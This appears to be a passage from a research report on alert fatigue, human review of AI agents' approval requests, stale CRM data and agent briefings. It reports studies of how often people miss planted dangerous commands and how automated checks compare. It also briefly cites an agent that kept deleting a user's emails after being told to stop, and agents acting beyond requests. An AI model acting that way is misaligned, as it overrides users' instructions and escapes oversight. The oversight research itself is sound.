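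Some of the junior doctors also said that an alert they dismissed in a second could still be useful, because it prompted them to think about the issue. Newton and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should not rely only on override rates and response times to measure alert fatigue, but should also ask people about their experience. That seems right, but self-reports have limits too. Many of the doctors believed they could recognise an alert correctly from a glance at its title or colour, and someone who misreads an alert that way may never find out.

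### Why organisations keep adding alerts

The people who approve alerts in Boston knew that staff ignored many of them. One member of a committee that decides on new alerts said the balance is "heavy toward over alerting is better than under alerting". Others mentioned pressure after safety incidents, fear of criticism from inspectors and distrust of clinicians. An employee who maintains the alerts called one with 20% acceptance "a really good" one.

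Incentives help to explain this. If a patient comes to harm, people may blame the committee if there was no alert, or the doctor if there was one and the doctor overrode it. Each new alert also seems like a small burden when a committee considers it alone, because it takes a few seconds of someone else's time and only slightly reduces the attention given to every other alert.

Removing alerts gets less attention. The same employee admitted that the hospital had probably fallen behind on checking whether existing alerts still worked as intended. Yet a few alerts can cause much of the trouble. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) reports that 11 of 1,500 interruptive alerts at one institution accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Users dismissed those 11 about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest. Three of them had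 recently become much more frequent, which can be a sign of a new software fault.

A sales manager who loses a renewal because of a wrong contact has a similar reason to add an alert. If the agent sends one whenever a contact's details are more than a year old, the account managers will get hundreds of extra messages a year, most of them about people who haven't moved. They will also have less attention for the agent's other messages, including requests to approve a discount.

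## Do people check an agent's requests for approval?

The sales manager might get a few approval prompts a week from the renewals agent. A software developer can get hundreds a day from a coding agent, so most of the evidence on how people handle these prompts comes from coding. Developers approve nearly all of them, which is mostly reasonable because most of the actions are safe. But when researchers planted dangerous or unwanted requests, people approved many of those too.

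### What the user sees

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before it changed a file or ran a command. It could read and search files without asking. The user can approve or reject each action, click "don't ask again", write a rule that allows certain commands in advance, or turn off all prompts.

Most approval prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). That line may not show people what they are approving. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that script.

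That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval prompts fail.

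### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. By August of that year the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's models improved during the year, so the rise may not mean that people became less careful.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are inattentive, just as a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests, only slightly fewer than someone who approves them all without reading them.

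Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, but only 3% of requests for individual actions. People probably read plans more closely, but a plan also contains many choices, and a user may reject it because they prefer another approach. Few people have a preference about how an agent lists the files in a folder.

People's settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had turned off all prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts people still received.

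Developers also admit that they don't read every request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47.7% of 107 software practitioners said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". However, 76.6% said they paid more attention to requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, so they seem to check selectively rather than not at all.

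Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote. Reviewing the code can't replace reviewing the actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

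Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

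### One dangerous command per session

Researchers can measure attention more directly with a seeded test, in which they place a known problem among ordinary cases and count how many people catch it. Anthropic ran one with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study.

1. The testers worked with Claude Code in a practice environment, not on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what.
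2. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command.
3. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran either way.
4. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check in which a language model reviews each action and blocks those that look harmful.

The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the automated check caught 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so readers can calculate how many commands both caught and how many both missed.

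| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers added little to the check. Of the 116 commands it missed, they caught only 6.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits research on visual search, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster than the others or had longer, more tedious tasks, so the effect of seeing more prompts could be smaller than the fall from 17% to 5%.

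The sample is large enough that the 13.6% is probably off by only about two percentage points due to chance. It's less clear how well the figure applies to ordinary work. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer whose own files are at risk would probably be more careful. But people who know someone is evaluating them may try harder than usual.

Anthropic also had a reason to welcome a low figure, because it published the results when announcing that auto mode would become the default. Anthropic doesn't say what the dangerous commands were, so it is hard to judge how obvious the danger should have been. It is also unclear who the testers were. The article calls them "professional testers", while a chart caption quoted by Willison (2026) calls them "paid developers". The difference matters because someone who tests apps for a living may not recognise a dangerous shell command.

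The check caught 89% of planted commands, but that figure may also overstate how well it works. A planted command probably has little to do with the user's task, which makes it easier for software to spot. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the company's employees asked for, the check missed 17%. Willison is convinced that automated checking is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that the check still let 11% of the planted commands through.

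### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model then graded how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a company's live database would score 7 for severity.

Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

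Users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have differed in their experience or in the work they were doing. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions but 3% of automated ones, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automated ones, and the advantage would disappear.

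Some of the harm in manual sessions may also have come from commands that nobody reviewed. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules. The comparison may therefore reflect how people set up manual approval more than how well they read prompts.

Despite its results, Anthropic advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on). *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto, a software company, who reviews every action by hand when working on such systems. It also describes a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who has set the check not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Under that rule, someone would have to approve every quote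 from the renewals agent, or about 20 a week.

This advice is compatible with the tester study, because someone who stops to check a few important actions may do much better than someone clicking through hundreds of routine ones. But the study didn't test that.

### When bad requests are common

Two independent experiments found much higher detection rates than Anthropic did, in situations where bad requests were far more common.

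| Study | Reviewers | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One request per session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers with an ordinary prompt | 50% | 45% |
| Yan | 34 people outside the software industry | 39% | 60% |

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in plain language, which probably helped.

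Some of the approvals in this experiment weren't mistakes. People seem to have judged whether they minded an action, not just whether they had requested it. Of the 34 people, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to, while only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Another group set rules in advance for categories of actions, such as spending money or deleting things. Although they chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually.

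Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much people miss because the approval prompt leaves out what they need to know. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and nothing in the prompt shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

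With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 33%. Organising the same facts around the consequence of the action reduced it to 24%, although this last drop could be due to chance. With this version, people took about twice as long over each decision as with the ordinary prompt and approved slightly fewer safe requests.

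The sales manager's prompt about the flooring wholesaler has the same problem. It leaves out the promise to hold the price, so reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't reveal it.

### Checking finished work

People also miss faults when they review what an agent has already done. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When faulty code passed the basic automatic checks, people fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 cases, even though they had been warned that the checks didn't cover everything. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

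People readily identified faults when the checks visibly failed, but any extra care they took afterwards may not have lasted. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and some tasks were harder than others.

A clearer display doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built a new display of an agent's steps and tested it with 12 people. The participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident in the answer.

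Reviewers may also become more lenient with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents submitted in 2025. Approval rose from 28% in their earliest reviews to 42% in their latest, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period.

Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who were gaining justified trust would have kept inspecting the code just as closely. But better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, and the study did not directly measure the code's quality.

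### Watching and interrupting instead

Some users stop approving each action and intervene only when something looks wrong. The Decoder reports that in a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, the share was over 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, and the interruption rate was about 9% for experienced users, compared with 5% for newer ones. Experienced users therefore hadn't stopped supervising altogether. However, people who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so these differences may partly reflect who kept using it.

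Surveys also suggest that intervening is common. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. In the one by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents. But the 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) rarely watched an agent work. They focused on planning beforehand and reviewing the results afterwards, possibly because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. The interviews were in mid-2025, before agents could handle tasks as long as they can now.

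Developers mostly intervene to correct an agent's direction. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task and 51% because it changed more than they asked for, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. An agent that misunderstands a task may spend ten minutes on the wrong approach, which gives the developer time to notice, whereas a command that deletes files can finish before anyone has read it.

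Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop. Someone watching the renewals agent would find it just as hard to stop its quotes, because nobody can take back an email once the customer has it.

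## How can an agent be built to cope with unreliable records and briefings?

An agent needs to judge whether its information is good enough to act on before it sends a quote, because nobody can take the quote back once the customer has it. A company can help by storing more about each fact, setting a rule for when to check it, and improving its briefings. Researchers have tested some of these measures on agents, but others are inferred from the evidence on records and handoffs, and nobody seems to have tried them in a sales or support team.

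### Dated fields

A dated field stores a value together with when someone last confirmed it, who that was and how they knew. The company also sets a decay rate for each kind of field, so that software can apply the currency formula and give the agent a probability instead of a bare value. On 1 April, the CRM might contain this for the flooring wholesaler:

| Part of the field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | The purchasing manager's name and email |
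| Last confirmed | 14 months ago |
| Confirmed by | The account manager, on a phone call |
| Decay rate | 0.255 a year |
| Chance it is still right | 74% |

The agent can now take into account that about a quarter of entries like this one are wrong, even though it still has no information about the purchasing manager's departure in November.

There is good evidence that dates help when an agent sees an old value and a new one together. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) stored real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for, and asked two models for the current version. When the search results included both old and new versions without dates, Qwen2.5-14B, a small model, was right 33% of the time. Showing the year beside each statement raised its accuracy to 98%, and raised GLM-4.6's from 68% to 96%. Removing the old versions worked just as well, but a company that does this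 loses the history.

The dates in that test were reliable, but some memory products for agents don't supply them. Murshed found that Mem0 returns no date showing when a fact was valid. Graphiti marks outdated facts as invalid, but its default search doesn't use the marks. The top result was current 35% of the time with the default search, and 83% of the time when Murshed put the valid facts first.

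Dating an old fact also doesn't seem to make an agent check it. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six notes and let them look up the sources of two before deciding. One note prohibited a discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the prohibition. Agents looked up that note's source in only about a fifth of runs, and about three quarters of their decisions followed the outdated rule. Telling them the date of the latest record behind each note made no clear difference.

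Nakayashiki added one sentence telling agents to give priority to notes that state a limit on one of their options, which raised the number of decisions that agreed with the current record from 16 out of 150 to all 150. The outdated rule concerned the most tempting option, so the sentence might work less well in other cases. Still, the result suggests that a company should tell the agent what to check rather than rely on the agent's judgement.

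Nobody seems to have tested whether agents decide better when given a probability. The closest evidence is from *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), which gave five models a false note about a user's access rights. When the note stated as fact that the user was an admin, the models wrongly granted 81% of requests. When it said the user was "probably" an admin, two Claude models granted none, and the other three models granted 24% to 40%. Models evidently respond to doubt, but by very different amounts, so it seems safer to have ordinary software do the calculations with probabilities.

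Other facts about a customer can make the probability more accurate. In *A Novel Data Quality Metric for Timeliness Considering Supplemental Data*, Heinrich and Klier worked with a German financial services company that had recorded many customers as students. They estimated that, among those who enrolled in April 2004, a medical student had a 92% chance of still being a student four years later, compared with 24% for an engineering student at a university of applied sciences.

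The company later learned when 1,510 of these customers had graduated or dropped out. A method that took the "student" entries at face value put 75% of them in the wrong semester. Using the age of the entry reduced this to 59%, and adding the course and type of university reduced it to 47%. These figures are based on the total number of people leaving each semester, so they don't show how often the method was right about an individual. But they support using separate decay rates for different kinds of customer.

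### When should the agent check?

If the agent acts without checking, its average loss is p × L, where p is the chance that the value is wrong and L is the loss from acting on a wrong value. If it checks first, it avoids that loss but pays the cost of the check, C, every time. Checking is therefore worthwhile when:

p × L > C

The wholesaler's contact is 14 months (1.17 years) old, so p is 1 − exp(−0.255 × 1.17), or about 26%. Suppose a check takes a few minutes of the account manager's time and costs $3. If sending a quote to the wrong person costs $40 in delay and extra work, the average loss is about $10, so the agent should check. If the agent is only sending a webinar invitation and a mistake costs $5, the average loss is about $1.30, so it should go ahead without checking.

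The same rule gives a maximum age for an entry, which depends on how the agent is about to use it. The table assumes the same $3 check and decay rate.

| Loss if the contact is wrong | Check if the chance of an error is above | Check if nobody has confirmed the contact for |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 60% | 3.6 years |
| $12 | 25% | 13.5 months |
| $40 | 7.5% | 3.7 months |
| $100 | 3% | 6 weeks |

The rule assumes that a check always finds the right answer before the agent has to act. If account managers answer only half of the agent's questions, each $3 question about the $40 quote saves about $5 on average instead of $10. The question is still worth asking, but it wouldn't be if the loss were $20, because it would then save only about $2.50.

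It also assumes, as the currency formula does, that the entry was originally right and that the decay rate is constant. However, *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) points out that facts change in bursts. A round of layoffs at a customer could make several contact records wrong within a week.

The loss is probably the hardest number to estimate, because a misdirected quote usually causes a delay of a few days but occasionally loses the whole renewal. The rule uses averages, so it isn't suitable for mistakes that would be unacceptable even once. It also leads to too few checks of a value that the agent uses often, because one check makes the next few uses safer too.

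This is a standard argument about expected costs, and nobody seems to have tested it on agents working from a CRM. Some evidence suggests that selective checking can work. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), an agent stored the reasons for each conclusion and used them to decide what to verify. It was nearly as safe as an agent that checked everything, and it made 37% fewer checks in the main experiment. However, the method only works for reasons the agent has written down.

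### Asking the customer and watching for events

The easiest check is often to ask the customer during the task. Before it sends prices, the agent could email the purchasing manager to ask whether they still handle the renewal. If a successor reads that inbox, the reply will also give the agent the new name. This advice is an inference. The check suits contact details better than promises about price, which customers have a reason to invent.

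The CRM can also update itself when something happens that confirms or contradicts an entry.

| Event | Update |
|---|---|
| An email bounces | Mark the address as wrong and lower the probability for the contact's other details |
| The contact replies | Reset the "last confirmed" date for the name and email |
| The customer signs a contract | Copy the end date and the signatory from the document |
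| A company register shows a new owner | Ask the account manager whether to combine any contracts |

The absence of an event is weaker evidence. In the Radius data, only about one email address had stopped working for every three contacts lost. If a third of departed contacts' addresses bounce and no current contacts' addresses do, an email that doesn't bounce lowers the chance that the wholesaler's contact is wrong from 26% to about 19%. That is still well above the 7.5% at which a $40 error justifies a check.

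News can also arrive after the agent has made a decision. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* recommends recording what each decision depends on, applying any relevant news to that decision until it is too late to change it, and checking again before acting. In its tests, fresh information at the time of the decision wasn't enough if the facts changed afterwards. For the wholesaler, the software would link the quote to the contact, the price and the parent company. If someone recorded the merger a week after the agent drafted the quote, the software would hold the quote.

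To do this, the software has to identify which customer the news is about. In Murshed's experiment, a method that looked for full names returned the current fact 97% of the time when every statement used the full name, but only 17% of the time when later statements used short forms. Customer ID numbers avoid much of this problem. Murshed also tested a method in which a model edits old entries as news arrives. With the smaller model, 13% of facts ended up with no version in the search results, and the model had deleted some facts that the news didn't mention. Marking an old value as superseded is safer than deleting it.

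### Recording calls and auditing records

If software captures calls and emails automatically, the agent depends less on people to report exceptions. Transcripts would include the account manager's promise to the finance director and the remark about the merger. The hospital evidence offers some support, since hospitals seem to have detected more harm mainly by relying less on staff reports. But nobody appears to have measured how many exceptions a sales team would catch this way.

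The main drawback of recording calls is the loss of privacy. A recorded call may include a customer's illness or an employee's complaint about a manager. European companies need a legal basis for keeping such recordings, and some US states require everyone on the call to consent. People who know they are being recorded may also save delicate subjects, such as a promise about price, for conversations that aren't recorded.

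A company can reduce what it stores by extracting the facts it needs and deleting the rest, but it should keep the sentence each fact came from. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) found that models answered less accurately when they got only a terse version of a complicated fact, and that giving them the original sentence fixed this.

A company should also check a random sample of records, because none of these measures shows how many errors remain. Suppose the software company checks 200 of its 1,000 contacts, all confirmed about a year ago, and finds 40 wrong. The error rate is then about 20%, give or take five percentage points. The decay rate is −ln(0.8), or 0.22 a year, with a plausible range of 0.16 to 0.29. At $3 each, the checks cost $600. The sample has to be random because checking only suspicious records would make the error rate look too high.

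The best evidence that finding and correcting errors is worthwhile comes from stock counts, since the count at the UK grocery chain seems to have increased sales. A CRM audit of this kind is a smaller step, because it is mainly meant to set the decay rate and corrects only the records in the sample.

### When an agent's guess becomes a fact

An agent that can write to the CRM can also add errors to it. Suppose it notices that the wholesaler's recent emails came from a sales assistant and guesses that the assistant is the new contact. If it enters the name in the contact field, next year's renewal will start from a guess that looks the same as a name the customer confirmed.

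Memory products can also turn what someone said into a plain fact. Kwon gave Mem0 and LangMem a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion, and both stored the promotion as fact every time. Stored memories can mislead an agent even when nobody is trying to trick it. In another test, Alice really had been an admin, but she lost that access in a conversation that wasn't given to the products. An agent using their memories then wrongly granted about 70% of requests.

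Labels aren't a reliable solution. When Kwon added "unverified" to the memories from Mem0, the models still wrongly granted 28% to 52% of requests, compared with 72% without the label. Telling the models not to trust the memory stopped the errors, but in a separate test where the memory was correct, the same instruction made every model refer every request to a person. With a staff directory as a second source, all three models tested made the right decision every time. However, that directory was always correct, and most companies' directories aren't.

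Errors can also build up when an agent reads its own notes. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted false records in a store, then had models answer questions from it and add their answers. Over time, most stores became either largely clean or almost entirely false. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, false records came to dominate the store in all 20 runs. Admitting only consistent answers made this worse, because the false records were consistent with each other. Adding verified facts early helped more than adding the same number later.

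These stores were artificial and started with many false records, so the results don't show how often this happens at real companies. Source marking, which means storing where each value came from, made no difference unless the marks were related to whether a record was true. A company should therefore use its audits to compare how often the agent's guesses and staff entries are right.

Kwon's results suggest another limit, since models trusted a claim that falsely cited a "system of record" as much as any other confident statement. So the software should set the marks itself and enforce rules based on them, instead of leaving the model to interpret them. Two recent designs do something like this. In *EA-Graph* (2026), a memory for coding agents, a model's proposal doesn't count as proven until software extracts it again or someone observes it. The software also does not answer from facts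 whose source has changed. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) keeps sourced facts separate from the agent's own conclusions, which it can revise.

Each value in the renewals agent's records could carry one of four marks: logged by a system, confirmed by the customer, entered by staff or guessed by the agent. A guess wouldn't be allowed to replace a value with any of the other three marks, reset its "last confirmed" date or count as a second source for it. The guess would also expire after the renewal unless someone confirmed it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach to the general rules that agents draw from experience. It keeps the raw records permanently and has the agent work out temporary guidance from them for each task, because a stored rule can reproduce its errors in later rounds.

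### A briefing format for agents

Some of the information the agent needs won't fit in a record's fields, so the account manager has to brief the agent on it. The format below adapts I-PASS, a hospital handoff programme. Medical errors fell by 23% after its introduction.

| Part | What it might contain for the flooring wholesaler |
|---|---|
| Urgency | The contract ends on 30 June, and the customer is still annoyed about last autumn's outages |
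| Summary | The purchasing manager left in November. The finance director now signs the orders and was promised no price increase |
| Actions | Send the finance director a quote at the current price by 8 April |
| What might change, and what to do then | If the merger with the tile distributor goes ahead, stop and ask about a joint contract. If the finance director asks for a discount, pass the request to the account manager |
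| Restatement by the agent | The agent says what it will do and which facts it is relying on, and the account manager corrects it |

Nobody seems to have tested this format with agents, and the headings alone may achieve much less than the full hospital programme did.

When the agent restates the briefing, it should add the facts it took from the CRM, say how old each one is, and list what it looked for but didn't find. If it only repeats the briefing, it will repeat the gaps too. For example, it could say that it has found no promise about the price and ask whether anyone made one.

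The format also has to be quick to complete, since some hospital staff gave up on a written I-PASS form that took too much work. With about 20 renewals a week and ten account managers, each manager would brief the agent about twice a week. The agent could fill in the dates, licences and past prices but leave blank the part about what might change, so that the account manager has to think about it.

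### How OpenAI supplies context to its data agent

*Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that works across 70,000 datasets, many of which look alike, to answer OpenAI employees' questions about company data. The agent draws on six kinds of context: how people have used each table, descriptions by experts, the code that produces the data, internal documents and messages, saved corrections, and live queries.

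Several of these need little help from staff. Software automatically refreshes the code-based descriptions, and the agent can query the data directly if stored information is missing or outdated. When a user corrects the agent, it offers to save the correction, so the user doesn't have to remember to report it. In one example, the agent spent over 22 minutes on a question without memory and 82 seconds with it. But some corrections apply to every user, so a mistaken one could spread widely.

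The agent asks about unclear instructions. If nobody replies, it makes a reasonable assumption, such as a date range of 7 or 30 days, and lists its assumptions with the answer. That works for a report, which someone can run again with different dates. Making assumptions would be riskier for a quote that goes straight to a customer.

OpenAI tests the agent on questions for which people have written the correct database query, but Xu and colleagues don't say how often it answers correctly. The agent can also learn what a table means from the code that produces it, but it can't learn about a promise made over the phone that way.

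### What the EU AI Act asks of companies

The EU's AI Act places duties on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, deployers of high-risk systems must ensure that input data is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, as far as they control it. The Act defines input data as data that a system receives or acquires and bases its output on, which seems to include CRM entries and briefings. These deployers must also assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months.

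These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The Annex III rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

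The same regulation relaxed a duty on all deployers. They previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now must take measures to support that understanding.

Under the EU's AI Act, an agent that renews software subscriptions for businesses probably isn't high-risk, whereas one that ranks job applicants would be. Even for high-risk systems, Article 26 doesn't explicitly require input data to be correct or up to date. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, comes closer because it requires companies to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, including the name and email address of a customer's purchasing manager.

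## How should alerts, approvals and exception reports be designed?

Even with good records and briefings, a company needs people to report exceptions. Suppose the software company's account managers notice 80% of the exceptions that affect renewals, report half of those, and enter 80% of the reports correctly. Only 32% of exceptions then reach the agent (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8). These rates are made up, but 32% is more than twice the 14% of harm events that staff reported in the 2012 hospital study.

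Fixing only one stage has a limited effect. If account managers entered every report correctly, 40% of exceptions would reach the agent, compared with 64% if they reported everything they noticed.

A second route can do slightly better than either. Suppose software searches call transcripts and finds half of all exceptions, whether or not anyone reports them. It would catch half of the 68% that the account managers' reports miss, raising the total from 32% to 66% (0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5).

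The gain is smaller if both routes depend on the same busy people, because the routes then tend to fail at the same time. Suppose the second route is a monthly form that the account managers fill in, and half the months are busy. In quiet months, ordinary reports cover 56% of exceptions and the form covers 90%. In busy months, they cover 8% and 10%. The averages are still 32% and 50%, but together the two routes catch only 56% of exceptions instead of 66%.

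So the second route should use software, the customer or a different team. Some hospitals have pharmacists review the drug alerts that doctors override. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a teaching hospital where pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. That is about one accepted change for every 40 reviews, so a second route through people can find real problems but may take a lot of work.

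The agent can also improve the first route by asking a specific question before each renewal, such as "Has anyone promised this customer a price?" This should work better than "Is there anything to report?" because people probably miss less when they know exactly what to look for, as in visual search. If the account manager reports a promise, the agent can reply with the corrected quote, so the manager sees that the report made a difference. Nobody seems to have tested this with agents.

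### Fewer alerts, ranked by severity

Many alerts aren't worth sending. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The others concerned problems that doctors were already dealing with or that didn't matter for that patient. At the teaching hospital with the pharmacist reviews, one combination of two kinds of blood thinner caused about half of the alerts.

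Some alerts appear at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert shown to doctors at Mayo Clinic when nobody has verified a patient's home medicines. It appeared about 303,000 times in six months, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. It can appear because a doctor has started this step before the pharmacist has finished, so waiting for the pharmacist would prevent some of these alerts. But about half of the hospital's interruptions related to regulations and compliance, which makes them harder to remove.

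After removing the worst alerts, a company can rank the rest by severity. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts at two US teaching hospitals. Both hospitals used the same service to detect drug interactions, but only one varied how it displayed the alerts by severity.

| Alerts | Accepted at the hospital with ranking | Accepted at the hospital without ranking |
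|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The hospital with ranking used hard stops, which prevent a doctor from continuing with the order, so the 100% doesn't show that doctors agreed with the alerts. The result for moderately severe alerts is more informative. However, the researchers didn't assign the hospitals at random, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap.

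Other evidence is less encouraging. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a study of electronic prescribing in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than other alerts. At the teaching hospital with the pharmacist reviews, doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts. Many were false alarms, partly because the software did not use patients' test results. A top severity category probably helps only if most alerts in it deserve attention.

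There is also no agreed way to rank drug alerts. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no consensus on how many levels to use or what to call them. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* recommends a common scale and suggests interrupting doctors only for severe interactions and showing the others less intrusively.

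### A daily limit on requests

The renewals agent could rank its requests by the average loss from not asking, then send each person only the highest-ranked ones, up to a daily limit. The table gives an invented example of one account manager's requests on one morning.

| Question | Chance of a problem | Loss if nobody catches it | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has anyone promised the wholesaler a price? | 5% | $2,000 | $100 |
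| Has a contact who hasn't replied left the company? | 21% | $200 | $42 |
| Is this contact still right for a quote? | 26% | $40 | $10 |
| Is this contact still right for a webinar invitation? | 26% | $5 | $1.30 |

With a limit of two questions, the agent sends the first two. The third is still worth a $3 check, so the agent holds the quote until the next day or asks the customer. The fourth would not be worth asking even without the limit. If requests pile up day after day, the agent is starting more renewals than staff can support, and the company needs to slow it down or give staff more time.

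Nobody seems to have tested a daily limit on an agent's requests, and the evidence for one is indirect. Clinicians in New York accepted a smaller share of reminders when they received more per visit, though the study didn't show that the extra reminders caused this. A limit should also help with the incentives that lead organisations to keep adding alerts, because a manager who wants a new kind of alert would have to decide which existing one to drop.

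### Sending each request to someone who can act

Mayo Clinic had an alert for patients who weren't under the right infection precautions. The hospital designed it for infection control administrators but later changed it to also interrupt nurses and other staff. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the hospital ended universal masking. At the site with the most overrides, bedside nurses felt the alert was outside their role. The researchers recommended sending it only to the administrators, without interrupting them. They also concluded that each alert needs an owner after launch.

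Individual skill cannot make up for poor usability, inadequate staffing or unclear accountability, according to *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026), a review of research on nurses' digital work.

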